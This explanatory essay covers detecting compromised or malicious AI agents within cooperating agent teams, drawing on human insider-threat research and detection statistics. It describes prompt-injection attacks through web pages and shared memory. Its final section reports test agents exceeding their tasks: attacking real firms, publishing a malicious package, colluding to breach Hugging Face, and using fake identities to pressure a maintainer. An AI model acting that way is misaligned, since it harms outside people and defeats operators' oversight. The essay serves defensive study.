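# Detecting a compromised or malicious agent inside a cooperating agent team

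## What counts as an insider, and how a detector is judged

An insider is a person or agent that has legitimate access to an organisation or computer system and uses that access against those who granted it. The term comes from the study of employees and spies. It is now also used for AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many steps, because companies give them access that only staff used to have. By June 2026, Google DeepMind was treating such agents as potential insider threats, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026).

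Suppose three agents build software together. A researcher reads documentation on the web, a coder writes and runs the programs, and a reviewer checks them before release. All three read and write one shared memory. The researcher opens a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction addressed to AI systems. The researcher follows the instruction and notes in the memory that the project needs an extra package, which the attacker controls. The coder finds the note and installs the package. The reviewer compares the code with the memory, finds that they agree, and approves the code. The attacker didn't need to steal a password, because every step used a permission that the team's owner had granted.

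Attacks of this kind work in practice. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) attacked teams built with the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A malicious web page got the teams to run the attacker's code 45 to 64% of the time, averaged across the language models tested. The agents were initially benign, and the attacks succeeded even where individual agents largely resisted hidden instructions.

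### Compromised, malicious and faulty agents

The researcher, the coder and the reviewer form an agent team, meaning two or more separately addressable AI agents whose outputs affect one another through messages, shared memory, votes or delegated tasks. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such teams, uses a similar definition. Agents that all run on the same language model can still form a team, but a single agent that plans, criticises and verifies its own work is not a team, however many times it calls the model. Many teams also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work and decides which agent acts next based on what the others report, so one false report can redirect the whole team.

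A compromised agent is one that an outsider has turned against its team, as happened to the researcher in the example through instructions hidden in a document. A malicious agent pursues harmful aims from the start because of its instructions, its training or its own choices. A faulty agent has no harmful aim but does its work badly, for example by misreading a page or inventing a fact.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones by whether they follow the team's protocol. A faulty agent follows it but sends wrong answers, because it errs or because the task exceeds its ability. An adversarial agent, which could be compromised or malicious, departs from the protocol and may, for instance, tell different neighbours different things. The paper assumes that honest agents, which see only messages, cannot tell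 error from attack. The difference may become a little clearer over time, since a faulty agent can correct itself once others show it better answers.

The literature on employees defines insiders differently. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It includes carelessness and accidents in the threat, such as mistyping an address and sending an email to a competitor. The agency revised its guide in September 2026 and, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), still counts negligence and unintentional acts. Bishop and Gates (2008), in *Defining the Insider Threat*, complained that no consistent definition had emerged and that this held back research on detection. This matters in practice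 because nobody can tell from a count of "insider incidents" that includes lost memory sticks how many employees deliberately acted against their employer. "Collusion" also has more than one meaning. CISA uses it for an insider who works with an outsider, whereas in the study of checks and controls it means that two or more parties who should check one another work together to defeat the check.

In the example, the important log entry is a note that the project needs a package. A compromised researcher would write it, but so would a malicious one or an honest one that had misunderstood the documentation. The other agents are no better placed to tell these cases apart. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) ran a six-agent team for analysing financial documents on language models from 2024. The agents could not reliably tell injected instructions from their teammates' legitimate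 messages, because both arrived as text through the same channel. Ahn and Chang (2026) found in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* that shared memory makes this worse, because a claim retrieved from it gains credibility from the team's past successes and no longer looks like one member's word.

Even when nobody is attacking, it is hard to work out from a log which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 380 ordinary runs of three agent systems, 220 of which failed. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. Their first, independent judgements agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An automated investigator with the full record named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right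 step in 30%. When it saw only what the agents had written, without the inputs or the system's configuration, the figures fell to 54% and 17%.

Newer methods have improved on this but still often fail. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested their method on two groups of failed runs from an older benchmark, 184 in total. It found the right agent in 74% of one group and 67% of the other, and the right step in 33% and 50%, respectively. Attribution is hard, they argue, because an early mistake passes from agent to agent, and by the time anything looks wrong, the log contains a string of bad steps, most of which result from the first.

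People can also disagree about what "responsible" means. Liao and colleagues blame the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, which in the example is the researcher's note. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it missed it, so they would name the reviewer. An investigator looking for a traitor could therefore apply a reasonable rule and still blame an innocent agent. More than half of ordinary runs fail, so a failed task is also weak evidence that any agent is a traitor.

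### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Automated detection uses two approaches, which Axelsson (2000) described for computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Signature detection compares events with descriptions of known attacks. In the example, a signature detector might hold a list of packages known to be harmful, and it would miss a package that the attacker had published that morning. Anomaly detection learns the normal behaviour of a given user, machine or agent and flags departures from it, so it can in principle catch a new attack or the abuse of a legitimate permission. However, a patient attacker can slowly train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

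How well anomaly detection works depends on who is using the account. In *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research*, Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo distinguish traitors, who misuse their own accounts, from masqueraders, who have stolen someone else's. A masquerader can log in as the victim but does not know the victim's habits, and they note that behavior "is not something that can be easily stolen." This is why card companies can spot fraud from spending patterns. Profiling is much less useful against a traitor, who may behave quite normally while doing harm.

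A compromised agent fits neither description. The attacker sets the goal, but the agent keeps using its usual tools in its usual style, so hijacking an agent comes close to stealing its behaviour after all. The attacker's task may still expose the agent if it involves files the agent seldom opens or teammates it seldom contacts.

### How many alarms are real

Four quantities describe a detector in use. The detection rate is the share of real insiders or attacks that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent people, agents or events that raise one. The base rate is the share of all people, agents or runs that really are malicious or compromised. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real insider or attack. It matters most to the person who has to answer the alarms, and it can be calculated from the other three.

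Write I for "this event belongs to an intrusion" and A for "this event raises an alarm". The probability that both hold is P(I) × P(A | I), the base rate times the detection rate. It is also P(A) × P(I | A), the probability of an alarm times the precision. Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' theorem:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / P(A)

An alarm comes either from an intrusion or from an innocent event, so P(A) is the sum of the two possibilities. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate:

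precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson applied this to a hypothetical small office with a few dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, 20 records a day contain traces of an intrusion, a base rate of 1 in 50,000. The results below assume that the detector can raise a separate alarm for each record.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
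|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | about 10 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | about 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 1,000 | 2% |

Only 0.002% of Axelsson's records are malicious, so if a detector caught all of them and wrongly flagged one benign record in a thousand, 98% of its alarms would be false. Missing almost a third of the malicious records would barely change that percentage. Benign records are so much more common that the share of false alarms depends mostly on how often the detector wrongly flags them. Statisticians call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records.

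The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that an event is an intrusion by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1 in 50,000, that ratio must be about 50,000 for an alarm to be as likely true as false. Axelsson found that several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imaginary office. At those rates, only between one in ten and one in a thousand alarms there would have been real.

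The same arithmetic applies to agents. Paul and Nandy's defences include a classifier that screens messages between agents for hidden instructions and has a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If one message in 1,000 carried an attack and the classifier caught every one, about 4% of its alarms would be real. A typical task in their team involves 15 messages, so if false alarms are independent, nearly 30% of tasks with no attack would set off at least one.

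Axelsson acknowledges that his inputs are assumptions, and the choice of what to count matters a great deal. His example assumes ten records per intrusion, which fits a brief network attack better than an intruder who spends an afternoon in a stolen account and leaves far more. In an agent team, the unit could be a message, a step, a whole run or an agent, and each gives a different base rate. A false alarm rate therefore means little unless its author states which unit it is based on.

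### The ROC curve

Most detectors give each event a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold above which an alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more intrusions but also flags more harmless events. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. A detector that decides at random lies on the diagonal between those points, so a useful one must lie above it.

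Ben Salem and colleagues tabulate eleven methods for detecting blocks of Unix commands typed by someone other than the account's owner. A method that looks for commands few people use caught 39% of the foreign blocks at a false alarm rate of 1.4%. Another, which aligns command sequences somewhat as biologists align genes, caught 76% at 7.7%. The second method catches more foreign blocks but raises more false alarms, so neither is simply better. A refined version of a statistical classifier called naive Bayes caught 75% at 1.3%, which is better than the first method on both measures.

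Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen intrusion higher than a randomly chosen innocent event. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means that every intrusion scores higher than every innocent event.

The area under the curve can badly mislead when attacks are rare. If a detector's detection rate rises in a straight line from zero to 100% as its false alarm rate rises from zero to 2%, the area is 0.99. Yet in Axelsson's office, only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be real, at any threshold along that line. The area misleads because it averages over all false alarm rates, and a security team could tolerate only the very low ones at the far left of the plot.

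### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can rarely measure a base rate, a detection rate and a false alarm rate in the same setting, and which of these they can measure depends on their methods.

Case records cover only attacks that were discovered, so they leave out every insider who escaped notice. Investigators study logs and court files and interview colleagues, as the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University did for their 2005 study of sabotage by employees. They look for precursors, which are things observable before the harm that are more common among insiders than among others. The records show what real attackers did, sometimes over months, but they usually have no comparison group of other employees. If most saboteurs had quarrelled with a manager, for example, quarrels are a useful warning only if most other employees had not.

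In a team experiment, the researcher plants a traitor among people or AI agents, knows exactly who it is, and can repeat the task without it to measure the harm. For AI agents, Yang and colleagues point out that an attack on a team may succeed for reasons unrelated to the agents' interaction, and that a control run without the interaction is needed to find out. Experimenters also choose the base rate, which is the share of members who are traitors. Lee and colleagues put one adversarial agent in a team of seven. A detector that catches 90% of traitors and wrongly flags 5% of honest members would have a precision of 75% in that team. In a workforce where one in 1,000 employees is an insider, its precision would be less than 2%.

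Testers run a detector over logs in which they already know which entries are malicious, so they can measure its detection rate and false alarm rate directly. The weakness of these tests is that the logs can be unrealistic. Ben Salem and colleagues found that most researchers trained their detectors on real activity but had to simulate the attacks. The harmless activity can be just as unrealistic. In a large evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates dropped sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false alarm rates did not change. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic.

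A field study follows a detector in use, with real staff or agents and analysts who investigate the alarms. It is the most direct way to measure precision at the true base rate and to observe how people react when most alarms are false. In 2000, Axelsson could find no experiments on that reaction for intrusion alarms and relied instead on research on power stations and paper mills. Field studies cannot easily measure the detection rate, because nobody knows how many insiders never raised an alarm.

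Formal models let researchers prove what follows from stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold in practice. They suit separation of duties, where no single person or agent can complete a sensitive task alone, because a proof can cover every move the model allows an attacker. In Lee and colleagues' model, each agent scores its neighbours' answers and discards up to a fixed number of the worst. If no agent has more bad neighbours than that number, and the network is well enough connected, every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent's own language model assigns the scores, so a persuasive lie can score well and pass the filter even when the theorem holds.

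## Case records of employees who attacked their employers

In 2002 the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began collecting cases in which employees had used computers to harm the organisations they worked for. They found 149 from 1996 to 2002 and published four reports on them, according to Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore (2008) in *Insider Threat Study*, the report on telecommunications and IT companies. For the report on sabotage, which has the same main title, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents in which a current or former employee or contractor mainly wanted to damage the organisation or hurt a particular person. They excluded insiders who were mainly after money or information.

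The researchers looked for cases in news and court databases and in the Secret Service's investigations. They started from the harm and worked backwards to when the insider first thought of the attack, noting what the insider had said and done. They read court records and investigators' reports and interviewed people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' offices, as well as one of the insiders. They then used this material to answer several hundred questions about each case. When they could not answer a question from the records, they left the case out of the percentage for that question, so most of the main figures are based on 45 to 49 cases.

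Of the 49 saboteurs, 59% had already left the organisation when they attacked, and employers had fired about half of those. 86% of the saboteurs held or had held technical jobs, most often as system administrators. Nearly two thirds of the victims were information and telecommunications companies.

One saboteur had become network manager within months of joining his company. He pointed a web camera at his colleagues, watched them from home, and phoned to tell them what he had seen. He left work without notice and was rumoured to be taking equipment. His colleagues attributed most of this to his being a "weird tech guy", and after recent changes in management they were afraid they would lose their jobs if they complained. After dismissing him, the company found that he still had some of its equipment and stopped his severance cheque. He phoned a former colleague and said he had backdoors (hidden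 ways into the network) and would use them to take it down. He did, and the company's commerce and communications stopped for two and a half days. The colleague had told nobody about the threat, and the company's vice president of information services first heard of it on a conference call with the researchers.

### Personal and technical warning signs

Keeney and colleagues recorded two kinds of signs. Personal signs concern the insider's life, mood and conduct at work, and technical signs are preparations made on the computer system.

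| Before the attack | Kind | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An event or series of events triggered it | Personal | 92% |
| The insider held a grievance | Personal | 85% |
| Someone noticed behaviour of concern | Personal | 80% |
| The insider told others of negative feelings, grievances or a wish to do harm | Personal | 58% |
| Others saw the insider as disgruntled | Personal | 57% |
| The insider had a disciplinary record | Personal | 31% |
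| The insider made a direct threat | Personal | 20% |
| The insider set up the attack technically | Technical | 27% |

The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with the employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). "Behaviour of concern" is a broad category that includes lateness, truancy, arguments with colleagues and poor work. Somebody at work noticed the behaviour in nearly all of these cases, and it had consequences in 74%. Employers had therefore often responded to the behaviour, but as a staffing problem rather than a security problem.

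Technical preparation included building and testing logic bombs (code that does damage at a set time or when an event occurs), installing backdoors and sabotaging backups. At a defence manufacturer, a system administrator moved the software that ran production onto a single server and bullied a colleague into handing over the only backup tapes. After the company fired him for mistreating colleagues, his logic bomb deleted the only remaining copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. Few cases were this costly, and 42% of victims lost $20,000 or less.

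In 37% of cases the insider's planning was noticeable, usually online. The researchers judged this afterwards, when they knew where to look, so it doesn't mean that anyone noticed at the time. In 31% of cases other people, most often coworkers, knew something of the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

Such knowledge helps only if people pass it on. For *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, sent employees three increasingly blatant recruitment messages based on real ones from foreign adversaries. At most 39% of employees reported them. The messages came from a stranger, and people may well be slower to report a colleague.

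Employers also tend to get vague signs early and specific ones late, if at all. Claycomb, Huth and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying indicators of insider threats*, built timelines of sabotage cases to find the first observable malicious act. In nearly 71% of cases, no such act occurred a day or more before the attack. Most of the earlier events were behavioural, not technical.

In an agent team, an agent that an attacker has hijacked through a web page won't show personal warning signs such as a grievance or a lost promotion. But if it creates an account or tampers with a backup, it leaves much the same traces as a person would.

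### Access and discovery

Only 43% of the saboteurs had authorised access when they attacked. Another 31% got in although their employers had disabled their access, and 26% used access that their employers had neglected to disable after they left. More than half were therefore no longer insiders in the strict sense, but they still knew the systems, the passwords and the security gaps. One software engineer had logged in from home earlier in the week and left the connection open. The company disabled his access just before firing him, but this only blocked new connections. He went home and used the open one to delete files that the factory needed. Another former employee logged in as his supervisor, because his old team routinely shared passwords.

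In 60% of cases the saboteur used a compromised account, typically someone else's (33%) or one they had secretly created (20%). In 92% of these cases nothing suspicious had happened on the account before the first incident, so watching it would have given no warning. Ben Salem and colleagues would call a former employee on a colleague's account a masquerader, even though the two may have worked together for years.

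People usually discovered the attack through the damage it caused. They noticed an irregularity in 63% of cases and a system failure in 42%, with some overlap. In 71% of cases, people outside the security staff, such as customers and supervisors, were among those who noticed. System logs then helped to identify the culprit in 70% of cases, so the logs often held evidence that nobody had checked in time.

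These figures partly reflect the anomaly detection tools of the time, which Keeney and colleagues described as expensive to run, only minimally effective and not widely available. The way they found their cases also affects the figures, because an attack that a security team quietly stopped before it did harm was much less likely to reach a newspaper or a court, and so to enter the study.

### Fraud and espionage

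Fraud cases look quite different. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 insider frauds from Secret Service files, all from 2005 or later and mostly against banks and other financial companies. All but one had led to a finding of guilt in court. In the 47 cases with a known timeline, the insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years on average before the fraud began. The victims then took an average of almost 32 months to detect it and nearly five more to call in law enforcement.

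Many of these insiders had money troubles or personal problems, but the researchers found no event, such as a divorce, a bankruptcy or a change of duties, that commonly came just before the fraud. One accountant had done so well that her supervisor gave her sole charge of two clients' accounts, one of them the supervisor's own staffing agency. The accountant added a fictitious employee to the agency's payroll and collected the wages for six years. The supervisor found out while preparing to buy a house, when she saw how much cash was missing.

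Fraudsters also seem less likely than saboteurs to strike others as angry. Cummings and colleagues summarise the first report in the Secret Service series, which covers 23 incidents in banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Managers had identified 17% of those insiders as disgruntled, whereas others saw 57% of the saboteurs that way. Financial gain motivated 81% of the banking and finance insiders, and revenge motivated 23%. In 85% of the incidents, somebody else knew of the insider's actions before or during the crime, compared with 31% for sabotage. Twenty-three cases are too few for precise comparisons, but the differences are large.

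Of the 61 fraudsters in the 2012 study whose position was known, 31 were managers or other senior staff. Their frauds lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for other employees, and the median loss was about $200,000, compared with $112,000. Many had earned trust through long service, so their employers checked them less. Among frauds whose means of discovery was known, audits uncovered 41%. Customer complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical means uncovered 39%, and fraud-monitoring software only 6%. Watching for angry staff in conflict with their managers would have been a poor way to find these fraudsters.

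British cases show a similar pattern of timing. The UK's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) reviewed insider acts from Britain and abroad for its 2013 Insider Data Collection Study. CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk* allows for both people who join an organisation to harm it and people who are prompted to act later. *Understanding insider threats*, a leaflet from CPNI's successor, NPSA, highlights the study's result on employees who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties changed afterwards, whom checks at hiring cannot catch. Sabotage is also a narrow category in CPNI's cases. *Insider Misuse of IT Systems*, another CPNI publication, lists it as one of five. The others are fraud; taking sensitive information out of the organisation; illegal lookups and corruption of processes; and helping outsiders break into a network.

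The main American collection of espionage cases is a database kept by the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC). According to Cummings and colleagues, it describes more than 150 acts of espionage against the United States using 200 variables, all from public information. They consider it an invaluable overview of espionage over time, but less useful for practical lessons than studies that add legal records and interviews with investigators, suspects and coworkers. According to *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider*, narcissistic and antisocial personality traits are the most common among people who commit espionage, yet they "relatively rarely lead an individual to commit malicious acts."

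### The critical-path model

The psychologist Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), drew on case collections and academic studies to argue that hostile insiders who commit different crimes share risk factors and follow a similar course. A person brings certain predispositions to the job. Stressful events add to the risk, the person begins to behave in worrying ways, and the organisation responds badly or not at all. Shaw's later overview, *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, also includes the "crime script", the steps by which the insider carries out the act.

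In an earlier paper, *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) define predispositions to include personality and social problems, serious mental health or medical conditions that affect judgement, a history of breaking rules, and risky contacts such as relatives with a criminal record. Stressors can be personal, such as a death or a divorce, or professional, such as a demotion. They also include welcome changes, such as a marriage or a promotion, because these take effort to adapt to. Concerning behaviours are breaches of rules, policy or accepted conduct on the job. A breach from before the person was hired counts as a predisposition.

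The organisation's response is perhaps the most useful part of the model, because an employer can change it. In one of the 2005 sabotage cases, a database expert with more than four years of excellent reviews complained to human resources that male colleagues had made sexual remarks and overridden her technical decisions. Human resources did nothing. Her reviews worsened, and the company demoted her and, after further complaints, suspended her. She resigned and found another job, then learned that her old employer had forwarded only the recent, negative reviews. She logged in through a shared account and deleted crucial data. Because the backups happened to be faulty, 115 employees spent 1,800 hours recovering and re-entering it. A competent response to her complaints might have prevented the attack at several points.

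Practitioners have often used the model since 2015 to discuss and detect insider risk, according to CREST, the British research centre that published Shaw's overview. It is popular largely because it matches their experience of real cases. But the model was built from such cases, so the match is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. It is also very flexible. Stressors and bad responses can occur at any stage, mitigating factors can offset them, and almost everyone has had a few of the stressors. A strong test would have raters apply the model to insiders and comparable colleagues without knowing which were which, then count how many of the colleagues appeared to be on the same path. In a systematic review of the wider field of insider threat psychology, Saddiqa and colleagues (2025) still found gaps in the research and a need for stronger theory.

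### Cases chosen by their outcome

All of these collections start from people known to have done harm, so they miss the insiders whom nobody caught and contain no ordinary employees for comparison. Even insiders who are caught often never reach court because, according to Cummings and colleagues, prosecution is difficult, costs too much when the loss is small, often ends in a mild sentence, and brings bad publicity. Cummings and colleagues also account for the missing comparison by defining a precursor's connection with the crime as hypothetical until someone has checked it against a control group.

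Of the saboteurs in the 2005 study, 96% were male, but 44 of the 67 fraudsters in the 2012 study were female. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the 2012 figure may reflect which jobs women held in those organisations, and do not conclude that women are more prone to fraud. The 2005 figure may likewise reflect the make-up of technical departments, where most of the saboteurs worked. Without knowing what proportion of their coworkers were male, we cannot tell whether being male was a warning sign.

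Hindsight also makes case records less reliable. DSTO, the Australian defence research organisation, noted in a report on insider attacks that earlier research relied on retrospective accounts. A colleague who has just learned that someone destroyed the company's files will remember that person's arguments and late arrivals but may have forgotten everyone else's.

The usefulness of the 80% figure for behaviour of concern depends on how many other employees show the same behaviour, a comparison the case records lack. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is a saboteur and that 10% of the others show behaviour of concern. A workforce of 100,000 then contains 10 saboteurs, of whom 8 show such behaviour, as do 9,999 of the 99,990 other employees. A manager who flagged everyone with behaviour of concern would flag 10,007 people, about one in 1,250 of whom would be a saboteur. By Bayes' theorem,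 the behaviour multiplies the odds that an employee is a saboteur by eight, but those odds start at about one in 10,000.

The 10% is an assumption that can't be checked against the 49 cases. If only 1% of ordinary staff showed such behaviour, about one in 126 flagged people would be a saboteur. If 40% did, which is conceivable because the category includes lateness and poor work, about one in 5,000 would be. At 80%, flagging people this way would be no better than picking them at random.

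Technical signs do better in this calculation because innocent people rarely produce them. Suppose that one ordinary employee in 10,000 does something that looks like planting a logic bomb or sabotaging a backup. Given the 27% in the 2005 study, an employer with 100,000 staff could expect to flag two or three saboteurs and ten innocent people, so about one flag in five would be correct. However, the employer would miss nearly three quarters of the saboteurs and would flag some of the others only hours before they attacked.

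### How common anger is

Shaw and colleagues came closer to a comparison group by measuring anger and warning signs in ordinary office email. They used 994 randomly chosen messages from Enron, the American energy company whose email became public after it collapsed in 2001. Three trained coders used one scale to count expressions of negative feeling or judgement, including sarcasm and veiled protest. They used a second scale to look for signs of insider risk, such as planning or rehearsing an attack, a sense of injustice, stressors and breaches of rules.

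Some negative sentiment appeared in 22% of the messages, nearly always at a low level. Only 36 messages, or 16% of the negative ones, also contained any sign of insider risk, and just two had a high score. A search for negative emails would therefore return mostly false alarms, even if every sign of risk were a real threat. Because most people write many emails, the share of employees who write at least one negative message is probably well above 22%.

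The researchers then scored messages from people they had chosen for a known problem or history. Ten came from insiders who later attacked their organisations. Another 13 came from Enron employees who had complained but, as far as a web search showed, had done nothing worse.

| Source of the messages | Average negativity score | Average insider-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Random Enron emails | 0.98 | 0.07 |
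| Ten real insiders | 47.7 | 17.9 |
| Disgruntled Enron employees | 79.6 | 26.8 |

Both scales clearly separated the insiders from the random emails. But the disgruntled employees and people in online chat rooms for depression scored higher than the insiders on both, including the scale designed to detect insiders. The groups are small, and because the scales count phrases, long messages tend to score higher. Even so, the scales seem better at identifying unhappy people than at identifying the dangerous ones among them.

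Shaw and colleagues cite the threat assessment specialists Calhoun and Weston, who distinguish "howlers", who threaten and complain, from "hunters", who plan an attack without announcing it. Calhoun and Weston argue that howlers may be much less dangerous. The sabotage cases partly fit this distinction. A fifth of the saboteurs made direct threats, but only one of them threatened the target. The others made their threats to people who were not affected by the attack.

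Changes in a person's messages may reveal more than their general tone. Shaw and colleagues also scored 17 emails from a stalker to his former lover, adjusting for length. At first he sounded distraught but not threatening. Both scores peaked just before he attacked her car, then fell. This single case was chosen because it ended in an attack, and it doesn't show how often an innocent person's scores would rise and fall the same way.

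### Choosing safeguards from cases

Case records are much better for learning which safeguards failed than for identifying attackers. An investigator can judge whether closing an account would have stopped an attack without knowing how many innocent employees resemble the attacker. Employers should close the account of everyone who leaves, and this harms nobody, whereas investigating 10,007 people to find eight saboteurs would harm many innocent people.

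The cases suggest that handling employee departures well is among the most important defenses against sabotage. A quarter of the attacks came through access that the employer should have disabled. In the 26 cases with information on shared passwords, 65% of the employers had not changed them when an employee left. The 31% who got in after their employers had disabled their access show that closing one account is not enough. Keeney and colleagues therefore advise employers to also end open remote connections and search for accounts that nobody can explain. These percentages overlap, so they cannot be added up to give the share of attacks that several measures together would prevent.

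Fraud calls for different priorities. Most of the fraudsters used access that their jobs gave them, and many were still employed, so closing former employees' accounts would have done little to stop them. Audits caught more of them than any other method did, and Cummings and colleagues recommend frequent routine and surprise audits of every employee, including the most senior.

Such rankings also suffer from selection bias, because a safeguard that works leaves few cases to record. Cummings and colleagues point out that software may have stopped many frauds before they did any damage or reached the police, so the 6% that it detected in their sample does not prove that it is useless. The cases also do not show what an attacker would have done if one route had been closed. To measure how much a safeguard reduces attacks, researchers would have to compare organisations that have it with similar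 ones that do not.

A single case can still expose a weakness that nobody had considered. A cancer research project dismissed a system administrator and immediately disabled his access card, but did not make sure that his colleagues knew he no longer worked there. When he came back after working hours and the card failed, another employee assumed it was faulty and let him in, and he deleted 18 months of research data.

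## Incident reports and staged tests of AI agents acting against their operators

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during security tests. In such a test an agent has to break into a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards in the models' public versions to measure what the models could do. The agents went beyond their tasks on machines the testers had given them, and no outsider had hijacked them.

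Unlike people investigating an employee, investigators could read an agent's actions together with its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They could also restart an agent from the middle of an incident, change what it saw, and check whether it did the same thing again.

### What the agents did

The Claude cases are the simplest because each involved a single agent working alone. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents across seven test runs. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and instead found and broke into a real company with the same name. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, according to Anthropic's *Investigating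 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In the fourth incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It expected its fictional target to install the package. Instead, fifteen real machines installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One machine leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

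A team of AI agents carried out the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a security test called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. The agents installed software from a shared repository and discovered they could leave one another messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

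The agents divided the work among themselves, although nobody had set them up as a team. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own chances of passing the test. These agents cooperated against their operator, whereas in the three-agent software team described earlier, one compromised member works against the rest.

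AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of a sustained attempt by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. This was mainly a single-agent case, but the messages and reused accounts gave it some features of a team.

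### What came before the harm

The saboteurs in the 2005 study had usually lost a job or quarrelled with their employer. The agents had no such history, but many had a task they could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

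Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model had also failed to reach their intended targets before they looked elsewhere. In several of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks are a risk factor but don't fully explain the behavior.

Smaller breaches preceded the Hugging Face intrusion by weeks. On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the software repository. On 12 May another agent left a note in the repository asking others for a file. By 26 May agents had got online, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw both the message board and the forbidden internet access. Agents gained administrator rights over the repository on 26 June and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In most of the sabotage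 cases that Claycomb and colleagues studied, by contrast, no malicious act was observable even a day before the attack.

The agents also wrote down their doubts. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", then decided that the internet it was using must be simulated. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Few human insiders leave such a clear record of their doubts while acting. But to use such sentences as an alarm, an operator would need to know how often agents write them and then do nothing wrong.

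### Who noticed, and when

On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents that were probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test and found the message board. But the on-call staff decided that the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also recounts. The alarm may have been easier to dismiss because agents that are supposed to be hacking will set off security alarms.

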